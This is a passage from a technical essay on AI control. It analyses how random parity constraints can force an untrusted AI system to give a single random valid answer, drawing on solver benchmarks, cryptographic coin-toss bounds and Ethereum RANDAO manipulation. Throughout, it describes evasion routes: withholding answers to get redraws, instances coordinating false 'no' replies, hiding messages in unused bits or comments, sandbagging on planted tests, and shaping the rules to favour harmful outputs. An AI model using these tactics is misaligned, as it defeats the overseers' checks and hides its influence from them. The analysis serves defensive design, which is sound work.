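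Extra constraints don't reduce this advantage. With twenty-four constraints instead of twenty-one, any given configuration, harmful or harmless, survives one-eighth as often. The bank would have to allow 74 draws for an honest system to have less than a 1 percent chance of finding nothing, and over 74 draws the bound for harmful configurations is 0.45 percent, almost the same as before.

Repeating a strict draw is better than using fewer constraints in a single draw. Pairwise independence guarantees only that the chance of no survivor is at most 1/(1 + μ). To get this below 1 percent in one draw, the bank would have to go down to thirteen constraints, and a harmful configuration could then survive in up to 12.5 percent of draws. Ten draws with twenty-one constraints each give the honest system the same assurance, and the chance that a harmful configuration survives any of them is at most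 0.49 percent.

The bank should also show the draws one at a time. If it published all ten together, the bound would be the same, but the system would see about five survivors at once and could send a message by choosing among them. With single draws, the system has to give up one survivor before it sees the next.

None of this helps much when the system favours a large share of the valid answers. Suppose it favours half of them and each draw leaves exactly one answer, which is equally likely to be favoured or not. Being allowed one refusal raises its chance of getting a favoured answer from 1/2 to 3/4, and being allowed three raises it to 15/16.

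### When the number of constraints is also random

The problem is worse for a bank that doesn't know N. In the standard reduction, the bank draws k, the number of constraints, at random from the whole numbers from 2 to 101. The AI system needs the constraints to search, so it can count them. If k is 2, about 262,144 configurations survive, almost certainly including some of the harmful ones. If k is well above 20, usually none survive. The system can therefore report finding nothing whenever k is too large to leave it a choice.

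For k from 2 to 10, the expected number of harmful survivors is at least one, so the bound on a single draw does not limit the chance of one. For k = 11, 12, 13 and so on, the chance of a harmful survivor is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and these bounds add up to 1. A harmful configuration is therefore available in at most 10 of every 100 draws, and pairwise independence guarantees at least 8.5. This rate is roughly 200 times the rate for k = 21.

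If the bank draws until it gets an answer, an honest system takes about five draws on average, and one that answers only when it can give a harmful configuration takes ten to twelve. The system can also wait for one particular configuration. That configuration survives two constraints with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, so it becomes available about once in 200 draws, compared with once in two million when k is always 21.

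The bank could ignore replies to draws with few constraints, but it needs an upper limit on N to decide how few is too few.

### Christiano's scheme

Christiano designed his 2010 scheme so that an AI would never have an incentive to refuse. It assumes the AI's main goal is for its operators to press a reward button before a punishment button. The operators can start as many instances as they like. Each instance gets one question and ten minutes to send an answer to a filter, which tests the answer and reports only "yes" or "no" when the ten minutes are up. The operators then destroy the instance and press the reward button for a "yes" or the punishment button for a "no".

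Since the filter tests every answer, the only possible lie is to withhold one, and that leads to punishment.

In the slow version, the operators ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until an instance finds one. They then fix the proof one bit at a time. The fast version uses binary search, which halves the range with each question. One search finds the length of the answer, and a second finds how many random constraints an answer can satisfy. The filter lets a full message through only after both searches, when a single string should be able to pass. Christiano estimates that a proof of length a trillion would take about 80 questions, about 40 for each search.

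The bank already knows that its answers have 100 bits, so it needs only the second search. It prepares one long list of random constraints and asks each instance for a valid configuration that satisfies the first k constraints. For k = 50 the truthful reply is "no", and for k = 25 it is "no" in at least 31 lists out of 32. For k = 12, about 256 valid configurations should remain, so the reply is "yes". After at most seven questions, the bank knows the largest k for which a valid configuration remains, and one more instance sends the configuration itself.

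Christiano writes in a comment on the post that one or two solutions are then left, and that a careful version would make the chance of error negligible. In the simple version, it is not negligible. If the bank's rules fix 80 settings and leave 20 free, the last k with a survivor leaves exactly one configuration for only about half of all lists. The bank could also ask whether there are two different survivors and start again with a new list if the reply is "yes". But a "no" is useful only if the bank can trust it.

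### Would an instance sacrifice itself?

Suppose the instance asked about k = 12 has an answer and withholds it. The search moves down to smaller numbers, later instances truthfully reply "yes" for 6, 9, 10 and 11, and the bank settles on eleven constraints. As with an understated count, the last instance can then choose among about 512 configurations, often including a harmful one. The instance that lied can see the first eleven constraints, so it knows in advance whether its lie would leave a harmful configuration available. The scheme therefore fails if a single instance is willing to accept punishment to help another.

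The commenter apophenia objected to Christiano's post that an AI can send bits of its choosing by falsely saying "no", since nobody can check that reply. Christiano argued that no instance would want to do this, but several other commenters argued that one might. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the instances could cooperate without communicating, because each can predict that the others are in a similar situation and will reason similarly. They wouldn't need to share a goal, as long as all of them did better by cooperating. Vladimir Nesov argued that if the instances gain anything from control over the outside world, they will coordinate to get it, and that splitting one question into many makes no difference.

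To coordinate this way, the instances have to agree on a target. The commenter jsteinhardt suggested the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message, since each instance could arrive at it separately. Each instance would say "no" whenever a truthful "yes" would lead the search away from that proof. Another commenter, nshepperd, suggested that instances with different goals could cooperate by withholding every proof except one that leads people to release an AI serving a mixture of all their goals. Each would get less than it would from an AI devoted to its own goal, but perhaps enough to outweigh the punishment.

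Christiano replied that he could let the instances talk freely, because the scheme doesn't depend on keeping them apart. An instance that cares most about its own reward gains nothing from what a later instance does with the world. He agreed that nshepperd's plan would break the scheme if the instances valued a later takeover more than a reward now, and gave examples of goals that would rule this out, such as making the first paperclip as soon as possible. In the post he had warned that an AI might accept punishment because it expects an escaped successor to press its reward button many times, so the AI has to care about which button is pressed first.

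Another defender, jimrandomh, put the argument in terms of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, each instance ranks avoiding punishment above everything else, so it prefers the outcome in which all tell the truth to the one in which all lie. But jimrandomh also thought a real AI was unlikely to have such preferences. For example, an AI that took over the world might be able to undo its punishment.

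In these exchanges, the difficulty shifted from the AI's replies to its goals. The commenter DanArmak objected that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it improves itself might be the hardest part of making any AI safe. Christiano thought this would be much easier for a simple goal like a button press than for human values. But in a note added to the post, he conceded that the argument requires a proof that a rational agent will act in a certain way, and that nobody knew how to prove such things. An AI that wants its reward button pressed might still refuse to answer if it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if it refuses.

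About two years later, Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, asked whether Christiano still believed in the scheme. Dai suggested that instances might commit to cooperating before they know which of them will have to make the sacrifice. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme doesn't work, and the note in the post now reads, "This scheme doesn't work at all." He also said that the problem as he had stated it was too loosely defined to be a real challenge.

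### What remains without the incentives

Without the incentives, the bank can no longer trust a "no", so it can't rely on the binary search to find the right number of constraints, or on the extra question to show that only one configuration is left. Christiano's conclusion that the AI has no influence over the answer also fails.

The first-moment bound still holds, because it does not depend on anyone telling the truth. If the filter rejects every final message that satisfies fewer than twenty-one constraints, a harmful configuration can get through for at most one list in 2,048, however the instances coordinate. To set that minimum, the bank needs an upper limit on N from another source.

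The restriction to "yes" and "no" still limits how much the instances can communicate. Seven replies can form at most 128 patterns, so they carry at most seven bits. The 80 replies in Christiano's larger example could carry up to 80 bits, enough for a short sentence in a compact code.

### Quitting a coin toss

Cryptographers met the same problem when they tried to toss coins over the telephone. Suppose the bank and its auditor draw one random bit together, the way they drew the constraints, and the bank opens its commitment last. If the bank dislikes the result, it can refuse to open the commitment. If the auditor then tosses a coin alone, the bank gets the result it wants three times out of four.

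More rounds of messages reduce this advantage but can't remove it, as Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*. Suppose two honest parties who exchange messages for r rounds end up with the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then at least one of the two can bias the other's bit by at least

ε/(4r + 1)

where the bias is the distance from an even chance. If honest parties always agree, then ε = 1/2, and for ten rounds the bias is at least 1.2 percentage points. The cheating party needs no special computing power. It follows the protocol honestly up to some round and then stops.

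At each point in the protocol, a party's default bit is what it would output if the other party stopped sending messages. The two default bits are independent before the first message, but at the end they agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. So at some step, one party's default bit must become more closely correlated with the other's. Cleve defines 4r + 1 ways of quitting. In nearly all of them, a party computes its default bit in a certain round and, depending on the bit, either stops at once or sends one more message first. The biases from these ways of quitting add up to at least ε, so at least one of them produces a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1).

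Cleve also describes a protocol that limits the bias to the order of 1/√r. The parties toss r coins in the way just described and take the majority. If one party stops, the other finishes the remaining tosses alone, so quitting can bias only one coin. With 101 coins, a single coin decides the majority only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 percent of the time. Later protocols reach the order of 1/r, so Cleve's bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

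The theorem applies when the honest party must produce a bit even if the other party quits. If the auditor may declare the toss void, the bank can prevent a result it dislikes but can't make the result it likes more likely. Likewise, with a single draw of constraints, the AI system can leave the bank without an answer but can't make a harmful configuration more likely to survive. The AI system gets more chances only if the bank draws again after a void draw.

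### Withheld contributions in Ethereum

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum offers evidence of how people behave when they can gain by staying silent. It uses a shared random value called RANDAO to choose the participants who add the next blocks of transactions. Time is divided into epochs of 32 slots, and each slot belongs to one participant, chosen with probability proportional to the money it has deposited (its stake). When the participant adds a block, it also adds a contribution to the random value. Its private key and the epoch determine this contribution, so the participant can't choose it. But it can stay silent, which leaves the random value unchanged and forfeits the reward for the block.

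Whoever controls the last t slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2^t random values, as Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) explain in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*. They calculated the best possible strategy and found that the gain is small. A participant with 20 percent of the stake can get 20.68 percent of the slots, and one with 5 percent can get 5.05 percent.

The gain depends on what the slots are worth. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) extended the calculation to slots of unequal value. In one of their models, a run of five or more consecutive slots earns a large bonus, as it might for someone manipulating a price. For a participant with 35 percent of the stake, the best strategy then earns at least 13.5 percent more than honest behaviour, compared with 5.6 percent when every slot is worth the same. The models are illustrative,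 and they note that such multi-slot profits are still rare on Ethereum.

A participant can gain far more if it wants a particular slot and has many epochs to prepare. In *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) simulated an attacker with 28 percent of the stake, the share of the largest pool at the time. It could secure a chosen slot 65 percent of the time by picking among about 24 random values per epoch. With 33 percent of the stake, it succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. The attacker also pushes other participants' blocks out of the chain, but it gives up only 1.1 of its own slots on average, a loss that is hard to distinguish from an ordinary network fault.

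So far there is no sign that large participants stay silent to influence the random value. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, examined two years of Ethereum data up to October 2024. The largest participant, Lido, had 47,694 opportunities to influence the value this way. On 12,883 occasions it published everything although silence would have won it more slots. In the 80 epochs where it missed at least one of the final slots, it later received 746 slots, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. The data count only slots, so they are weaker evidence about attempts to win a single valuable one. Lido is also a pool of many operators with a reputation to protect, so its restraint is little evidence of how an AI system would behave.

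This test was possible because a participant's stake determines how many slots it should get by chance. The bank has no equally precise figure for how often its AI system should find a survivor.

Some remedies for Ethereum limit the number of options. In the proposal *Unpredictable RANDAO*, for example, a committee produces each contribution, so a participant with the last t slots can choose among t + 1 values instead of 2^t. For five slots, that is 6 values instead of 32. Nagy and colleagues also discuss verifiable delay functions, which take a long time to compute but whose results anyone can check quickly. With these, the random value becomes known only after the deadline for contributions, so nobody can use it to decide whether to stay silent. The bank can't use this remedy because the AI system must see the constraints before it can search for a survivor.

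### Rules for handling silence

The table compares five rules the bank could adopt, assuming twenty-one constraints and an honest system that finds a survivor whenever one exists.

| Rule | Chance that the bank ends up with a harmful configuration | Cost to an honest system |
|---|---|---|
| Draw until the system answers | 100% if the system holds out | at most 2.7 draws on average |
| One draw only | at most 0.049% | no answer for 50% to 62.5% of questions |
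| Ten draws at most | at most 0.49% | no answer for at most 0.9% of questions |
| Unlimited draws, with a penalty for each silence | at most 0.13% if the penalty deters refusals, otherwise up to 100% | at most 1.7 undeserved penalties per question on average |
| A new draw only after a proof that nothing survived | at most 0.13% | a proof for every empty draw |

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes a design that allows only one attempt. The operators destroy the AI, then check whether it left an acceptable output, and release nothing if it didn't. This suits a bank that has many questions and can do without an answer to any one of them. But if the engineers reword the rules slightly and ask again, that counts as a second draw.

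With a fixed limit, the bank likewise has to count every draw for the same question, including those made by another department or with another copy of the same model. It also has to be willing to give up after the tenth draw. If the AI system expects an exception when the bank badly needs a configuration, the limit no longer deters the system from waiting.

Penalizing silence works well when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the system loses s for each silent draw and gains V if a harmful configuration is accepted. Each refusal gives it one more draw, which has at most a 1/2,048 chance of leaving a harmful configuration, so refusing is worthwhile only if V is more than 2,048 times s. An honest system loses at most 1.7s per question on average, and the bank can offset this with a bonus of the same size for every answer.

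Alpturer and colleagues calculated penalties of this kind for Ethereum. Under their design, a missed slot costs more the closer it is to the end of the epoch, and several missed slots together cost more than the same number apart. A large enough penalty makes honest behaviour practically the best strategy in all their models, but the amount needed rises with the participant's stake and the value of the slots. Honest participants who run their own equipment would rarely pay much, because they miss only 1 to 2 percent of their slots, mostly at harmless times. The bank's system, by contrast, would be silent in at least half of all draws even if it were honest. The larger difficulty, which also defeated Christiano's scheme, is that the bank doesn't know what V is or whether the system cares about the penalty at all.

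The last rule works without any assumption about motives. Every draw has either a survivor or a proof that there is none, never both. A system that has to supply one or the other can't get a new draw by hiding a survivor. It can choose only among the survivors of the first draw that leaves any, and the share of harmful answers is then at most one in 768. However, if an honest system can find survivors but can't write the proofs, the bank would treat it like one that refuses.

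A check that takes less work is to give the same constraints to a second system whenever the answerer reports an empty draw. If the second system finds a survivor, the engineers can use that draw instead of making a new one. If it finds none, that doesn't prove the draw is empty, just as a paid rival's failure to find a second survivor doesn't prove there is only one.

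## How much harder do the constraints make the search?

With twenty-one parity constraints, the AI system has to find one particular configuration instead of any of a million. Software built to handle parities can often do this if the question is a formula. If the answer is a proof or a program, the system may easily write a valid one but fail to find the one that satisfies the constraints. The bank's chance of getting an isolated answer is therefore the isolation probability multiplied by the chance that the system finds that answer. If the isolation probability is 25 percent and the system finds the isolated answer one time in ten, the bank's chance is 2.5 percent.

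### Why solvers struggle with parities

Most modern satisfiability solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver picks a value for one variable and works out which values this forces for others. For example, if x1 and x2 are false, the clause (x1 OR x2 OR x3) forces x3 to be true. When its choices lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks.

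If a parity constraint covers 50 of the bank's settings, such a solver can't use it to deduce any setting until the other 49 have values. If the solver then reaches a contradiction, the new clause may exclude only one of the 2^50 possible patterns of those settings.

Better guesses don't always help. Beame and Sun (2026) explain in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* that a clause-learning solver that finds a formula unsatisfiable has in effect produced a proof in Resolution, a system that derives each new clause from two earlier ones. For some sets of contradictory parity equations, every Resolution proof is exponentially long, however well the solver guesses.

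Gaussian elimination avoids this by adding whole equations. Suppose x1 + x2 + x3 is even and x1 + x2 + x4 is odd. Adding the two shows that x3 + x4 is odd, so x3 and x4 differ, whatever x1 and x2 are. A solver that works only with clauses would have to try values for x1 or x2 first. *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (Soos and Bryant, 2023) reports that CryptoMiniSat, which combines both methods, took one second to refute a parity formula of the kind that defeats clause learning.

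### Combining clauses and equations

CryptoMiniSat runs clause learning on the clauses and Gauss–Jordan elimination, a form of Gaussian elimination, on the parity constraints. As it guesses values, it checks whether the equations now force the value of another variable or contradict each other. These checks take a lot of computation, but they can help. In tests on the Trivium cipher, *Extending Clause Learning SAT Solvers with Complete Parity Reasoning (extended version)* (2012) found that a solver with Gauss–Jordan elimination needed the fewest guesses and solved the most formulas.

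Early versions of CryptoMiniSat stored clauses and parities separately, which created another problem. Solvers rely heavily on simplifying the formula before and during the search, but CryptoMiniSat couldn't apply some of these simplifications to variables that appeared in parities. Random constraints involve nearly all the variables that matter. Soos and Meel (2019), in *BIRD*, solved this by translating back and forth:

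1. Cut each long parity into short ones of about four variables, linked by helper variables, and write these as clauses.
2. Simplify the whole formula with the usual methods.
3. Recover the parities from the simplified clauses.
4. Run clause learning and Gauss–Jordan elimination together.
5. When the next simplification is due, discard the recovered parities and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the hardest. A parity on three variables corresponds to four clauses, but the simplification may have replaced some of them with shorter clauses that imply them. The recovery method therefore looks for clauses that imply those four rather than for exact copies.

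Beame and Sun's solver, Xorcle, goes further by working with clauses such as "x and y are equal, or y and z differ". It can guess whether two variables are equal without guessing either value. In their tests it solved more cryptographic formulas than any other solver, including CryptoMiniSat.

### Evidence from counting programs

The best evidence on how well solvers handle random parity constraints comes from ApproxMC, the counting program described earlier. It uses CryptoMiniSat to list the few dozen valid answers that remain after it adds the constraints. The formulas it is run on typically have around 2^60 valid answers, so it has to add more than fifty constraints to leave so few.

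This is nearly the same task as finding a lone survivor. A solver that can list all of the roughly 64 configurations that survive fourteen constraints can test them against seven more almost instantly. So an answerer that can run ApproxMC successfully on a formula can also find the survivor when the bank isolates one.

The table shows how many formulas successive versions could count with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. A version's total can differ slightly between experiments.

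| Improvement | Formulas tested | Counted before | Counted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating parities back and forth (ApproxMC3) | 1,896 | 492 | 1,140 |
| Faster handling of parities (ApproxMC4) | 1,896 | 1,148 | 1,225 |
| Constraints on fewer variables (ApproxMC4 with Arjun) | 1,896 | 1,209 | 1,596 |
| Fewer repetitions (RoundMC) | 1,890, a harder set | 998 | 1,202 |

Soos, Gocht and Meel made the second improvement, described in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving*, after finding that the program spent over 99 percent of its time in the solver. Among other changes, they stopped the solver from checking clauses that the recovered parities already covered. The last row is weaker evidence about search, because RoundMC sends the solver the same kinds of query as ApproxMC4. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) reports that RoundMC needs 19 rounds instead of 117 to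 reduce the chance of a bad estimate to one in a thousand.

In the most recent tests, counters that use random parities did well on some kinds of formula and poorly on others. Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, tested 661 formulas, mostly from software verification and cryptography, with a one-hour limit. ApproxMC counted 640 of them and the best exact counter 418. In *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks* (2025), a counter that uses random parities handled networks with up to 4,000 variables on one problem, while two specialised tools reached 321. But *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) used 3,194 formulas about models built from many decision trees, and there ApproxMC counted 579, an exact counter 721, and a program designed for the purpose 1,552.

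Parity constraints are easier for solvers than some alternatives. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) compared three families of random constraints on 3,119 SMT formulas, which generalize Boolean formulas. Its program counted the solutions of 456 formulas with parity constraints, but only 33 and 40 with the other two families.

UniGen, a related program, draws a nearly uniform random answer by listing a small group of survivors and picking one at random. In Shaw and Meel's tests, it produced 500 such answers for 641 of the 661 formulas, in a median time of 78 seconds. CMSGen, which randomises the solver's guesses and adds no parity constraints, produced 500 answers for 660 formulas in a median time of 1.2 seconds, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are nearly uniform. The difference shows roughly how much time the guarantee adds, although UniGen's time also includes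 estimating the number of answers.

All this software is freely available, so a bank whose question looks like these formulas doesn't need an AI system. It could run UniGen itself and get a nearly random configuration. The benchmarks provide little evidence about questions that are too hard for the bank's own solver.

### The hardest number of constraints

Dudek, Meel and Vardi (2017), in *The Hard Problems Are Almost Everywhere For Random CNF-XOR Formulas*, found that CryptoMiniSat's running time grew exponentially on random 3-SAT formulas with random parities, even when the solver could handle the clauses alone and the parities alone in polynomial time. With two clauses and 0.3 parities per variable, the median time doubled about every 29 variables. They stopped runs at ten seconds, but if the trend continued, a formula with 1,000 variables would take over a year.

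The growth was fastest near the number of parities at which formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. Isolation has to operate near this point because it needs the average number of surviving solutions to be about one half. Formulas from real applications have structure that solvers can exploit, which probably explains why ApproxMC does so much better on them.

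Dudek and colleagues suspect that the search is harder because parities leave the surviving answers far apart. Without parities, two valid answers may differ in only one bit, so a solver can often fix an almost valid answer with a small change. But changing one bit of an answer flips about half of its parities, so the nearest other survivor is usually many bits away.

### Shorter constraints

One way to help the solver is to include each position in a constraint with a probability p below 1/2. Two answers that differ in d positions then have the same parity on a constraint with probability

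(1 + (1 − 2p)^d)/2

For p = 1/2 this is always 1/2, which is what pairwise independence requires. For smaller p it is higher, especially when d is small, so similar answers tend to survive together.

Suppose the bank's twenty-one constraints involve only five settings each on average, so p is 5 percent. If one valid configuration survives, another that differs from it in a single setting has a 34 percent chance of surviving too, compared with one in two million under ordinary constraints. If the two differ in twenty settings, the chance is about one in 190,000. *Approximate Model Counting, Sparse XOR Constraints and Minimum Distance* (Boreale and Gorla, 2019) studies how short constraints can be while keeping the guarantee on a count, and relates this to the minimum distance between answers.

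If the rules fix 80 settings and leave 20 free, every free setting must appear in at least one constraint, because changing one that doesn't would give another survivor. With five settings per constraint, only about one draw in 4,000 meets this condition, so the chance of isolation falls from 29 percent to less than 0.025 percent.

The bound on harmful configurations still holds for each draw, since it doesn't depend on how the bank picks the subsets. But the average number of survivors also stays at 1/2, so if survivors come in large groups, most draws leave no survivors. The bank then needs more draws, which raises the overall risk.

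Counting is less sensitive to this, because it only needs the number of survivors to stay close to its average. Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, proved that the i-th constraint can include each position with probability of order (log i)/i. Their program kept ApproxMC's guarantee and ran significantly faster than ApproxMC4 in tests on 1,893 formulas. However, their proof has to account for the number of valid answers, which is unnecessary with pairwise independence.

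If the constant factor is 1 and no probability exceeds 1/2, the bank's first four constraints would involve about 50 settings each and the twenty-first about 21. A configuration that differs from a survivor in one setting would then also survive in about one of every 8,000 draws. Moderately shorter constraints may therefore isolate answers almost as well as long ones, but Meel and Akshay's theorem is about counting and doesn't guarantee this.

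Shorter constraints don't always make the search easier either. On random formulas, Dudek and colleagues found the same exponential growth for every p between 15 and 90 percent, but faster growth for p between 5 and 10 percent.

### Constraints on fewer positions

When some bits of an answer determine the rest, a better remedy is to leave the determined bits out of the constraints. *Arjun* (Soos and Meel, 2021) describes a program that looks for a small set of variables that fixes all the others. To test whether the set determines a variable x, the program uses a solver to look for two valid answers that agree on the set but differ on x. If there are none, x can be left out. If the solver takes too long, the program keeps x, so the final set may be larger than necessary but still determines everything else.

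If 30 of the bank's settings determined the other 70, a constraint would need only about 15 settings instead of 50. Any two valid configurations would differ somewhere among the 30, so they would still survive independently of each other, and the 25 percent guarantee would still hold. Shorter constraints can make the search much faster. With Arjun, ApproxMC4 counted as many formulas in 34 seconds each as it did without Arjun in 5,000 seconds each, and UniGen3 sampled from 1,354 formulas instead of 1,035. In Shaw and Meel's tests, Arjun allowed ApproxMC to count 473 more of the 661 formulas.

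The method fails if the chosen positions don't determine the rest. If the AI system proposes the 30 settings and one of the other 70 is free, every survivor exists in two versions, and the system can choose between them. The bank should therefore either run Arjun itself, which succeeded on 1,880 of the 1,896 test formulas, or require a proof that the 30 settings determine the others. If nearly all the settings are free, no small set determines the rest.

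If the rules force settings 3 and 7 to be equal, a parity constraint on just those two keeps either all valid answers or none. Thornton's counter, in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026), avoids such constraints by using a solver to find the parities that all valid answers share, then drawing constraints only on the settings that remain free.

### When the answer is a proof or a program

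An answerer that could solve any satisfiability question could also handle the constraints, because adding them to a formula only produces another formula. But people and AI systems don't usually write proofs by solving a formula for the proof's bits. They combine known techniques, adapt earlier work and check each part as they go.

Parity constraints give them no such guidance. A mathematician can check a lemma before finishing the proof, but can't know the parity of half the bits in a file until the file is complete. If the parity is wrong, the mathematician can't tell which part to improve. Writing complete answers and testing each one would take about two million attempts for each answer that satisfies twenty-one constraints. Each further constraint would double that number.

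Suppose an answerer's methods can produce M of the N valid answers. When the bank has chosen the number of constraints so that half an answer survives on average, no valid answer is more than twice as likely as another to be the lone survivor. The chance that the lone survivor is one the answerer can produce is therefore within a factor of two of

M/N

An answerer can thus be very capable and still fail almost every time. Suppose a theorem has 2^1000 valid proofs of a given length and an AI system could write any of 2^900 of them. Without constraints, any one of those would be enough. If the constraints leave only one valid proof, the chance that the system could write it is about 1 in 2^100.

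Some answers have a structure that makes the surviving one easy to find. Suppose a program has 30 places where two lines of equal length can be swapped without changing what the program does. Each swap changes a known set of bits, so it also changes a known set of parities. Gaussian elimination can then quickly find a combination of swaps that meets 21 parity constraints, if one exists.

This helps the bank only if it has counted all these versions in N. Otherwise the AI system can start from the program it prefers and reorder the lines until the program meets the constraints. If comments can hold any text, it can do the same by editing a comment. The bank should forbid comments and require a fixed layout, or add enough constraints to cover the extra versions.

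### The overall chance of getting an answer

Let f be the chance that the answerer finds the survivor when exactly one is left. Then

P(the checker gets an isolated answer) = P(isolation) × f

The isolation probability depends on the valid answers and the constraints, and is at least 25 percent for the bank. The other factor, f, depends on the answerer and how long it can search, and no theorem prevents it from being practically zero. If the bank doesn't know N and picks the number of constraints at random, f multiplies the guaranteed 1/533 instead of 25 percent.

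A low f also weakens the protection against harmful configurations, because the bank needs more draws. The table uses twenty-one constraints and the 1,024 configurations that open the server.

| Chance of finding a lone survivor, f | Chance of an isolated answer per draw, at least | Draws needed on average, at most | Chance that a harmful configuration survives in that many draws, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
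| 100% | 25% | 4 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 40 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 400 | 20% |

The system may also find some survivors more easily than others. If it has prepared a list of the 1,024 harmful configurations, it can test them all against new constraints in a fraction of a second. Suppose it always finds a harmful survivor this way but finds only 1 percent of the others, and that every configuration is equally likely to be the lone survivor. Even if the system submits every isolated answer it finds, about 9 percent of them will be harmful, compared with 0.1 percent for a random choice.

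The bank can estimate f by planting answers, as it could to test a rival system. It picks a configuration at random, writes rules that allow it along with many others, and draws constraints that the configuration satisfies. It then checks how often the system finds a survivor. The planted questions have to resemble the real ones, and the system must not be able to tell them apart. Even then, a low score could mean that the system can't find the survivors or that it is hiding its ability so that later refusals look honest.

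## What influence remains when exactly one string survives?

If twenty-one constraints leave exactly one valid string, the AI system has no choice left. But it may have influenced the result earlier, by helping to write the bank's rules or by using bits that the engineers forgot to count. If most valid configurations are bad, a random one will probably be bad.

### One content, many spellings

Two strings can mean the same thing. Suppose fifteen of the bank's settings matter only when remote login is on, and the rules accept any values for them when it is off. Then one way of running the server without remote login, content A, can be written as 2^15 = 32,768 different strings. Another configuration, content B, has remote login on and only five settings that have no effect, so it can be written as 2^5 = 32 strings.

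Isolation picks a string, so it picks a content roughly in proportion to its number of spellings. With twenty-one constraints, each valid string is the only survivor in between one draw in 2^22 and one in 2^21. The lone survivor is therefore a spelling of A in between one draw in 128 and one in 64, and a spelling of B in between one in 131,072 and one in 65,536. A is about a thousand times likelier, even if the engineers would be equally happy with either. (Random weights favour A too, because its lightest spelling avoids the weight at every idle position.)

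The same proof or program can be written in many ways. A writer can rename variables, add unused steps, and reorder independent steps. Ten independent lemmas can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If every file has the same length and free text fills the leftover space, shortening a proof by ten bits gives 1,024 times as many ways to fill the remaining space. Christiano's search for the shortest proof leaves little room for unused steps but still allows renaming and reordering.

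Unequal numbers of spellings help the answerer if the contents it prefers have many spellings, or if it can arrange for them to, but the inequality alone gives it no control.

### Unused bits

Suppose the bank adds an r-bit notes field to each configuration, and the AI system may fill it as it likes. The engineers still impose 21 constraints because they are counting the 2^20 configurations rather than the possible strings. The system can then choose any configuration it prefers and look for notes that meet the constraints by solving 21 equations in r unknown bits, as it could with a program's comments.

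| Unused bits r | Chance that one particular configuration can pass | Chance that at least one of the 1,024 harmful ones can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005% | at most 0.049% |
| 11 | about 0.1% | at least 50% |
| 21 | about 61% | at least 99.9% |
| 31 | over 99.9% | practically 100% |

Each unused bit roughly cancels one constraint, so the system can again choose its configuration once the number of unused bits, r, reaches the number of constraints, k. If any of the 1,024 (2^10) harmful configurations would do, it needs about ten fewer unused bits.

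The engineers can fix this by counting strings. A 21-bit field makes 2^41 valid strings, so they need 42 constraints. This also makes the notes useless for hidden messages. If every configuration had room for a 20-character comment, at 8 bits per character, only one in 2^160 valid strings would contain a given text.

Alternatively, the filter can set all notes to zero before it checks the parities. The spellings of a configuration then pass or fail together, and twenty-one constraints are enough. Before the check, the filter can also switch off every setting that has no effect, which leaves A and B with one spelling each. It has to release this standardised copy, because the system could hide a message in the original.

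Standardising works only as far as the checker can recognise different ways of writing the same content. It can strip comments from a program and rename variables in order of appearance, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing.

### Influence through the question

Even if the bank draws the constraints after the rules are final, an AI system that helps write the rules can change which configurations are valid. Suppose the system proposes a few sensible-looking rules that cut the valid configurations from 2^20 to 4,096 but keep all 1,024 harmful ones. The harmful share of valid configurations rises from one in 1,024 to one in four, and the system doesn't need to influence the random draw.

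The answer format can also influence which string survives, though less visibly. If each harmful configuration has ten idle bits and the others have none, there are 2^20 harmful strings and almost exactly as many harmless ones. The lone survivor is then about as likely to be harmful as not, although the rules allow the same server behaviours as before. Counting the strings correctly doesn't help, because the count includes all the extra spellings that the idle bits create.

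Finally, the system could influence the test program. Any string that a faulty test accepts counts as valid, so the string that survives the random constraints may well be one that breaks the rules.

A question can easily go wrong even without an adversary, as experience with formal proofs shows. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems and later versions of them. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, some about the same problem in several versions. For 398 of the warnings, the checks also proved a fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may have a different meaning.

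The test can also be faulty. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success without a properly checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

The choice of axioms can also decide how hard a question is. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, leaves out a formal version of Vaught's conjecture in logic because that version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. The usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, so an answerer allowed to add it as an axiom could easily prove that version.

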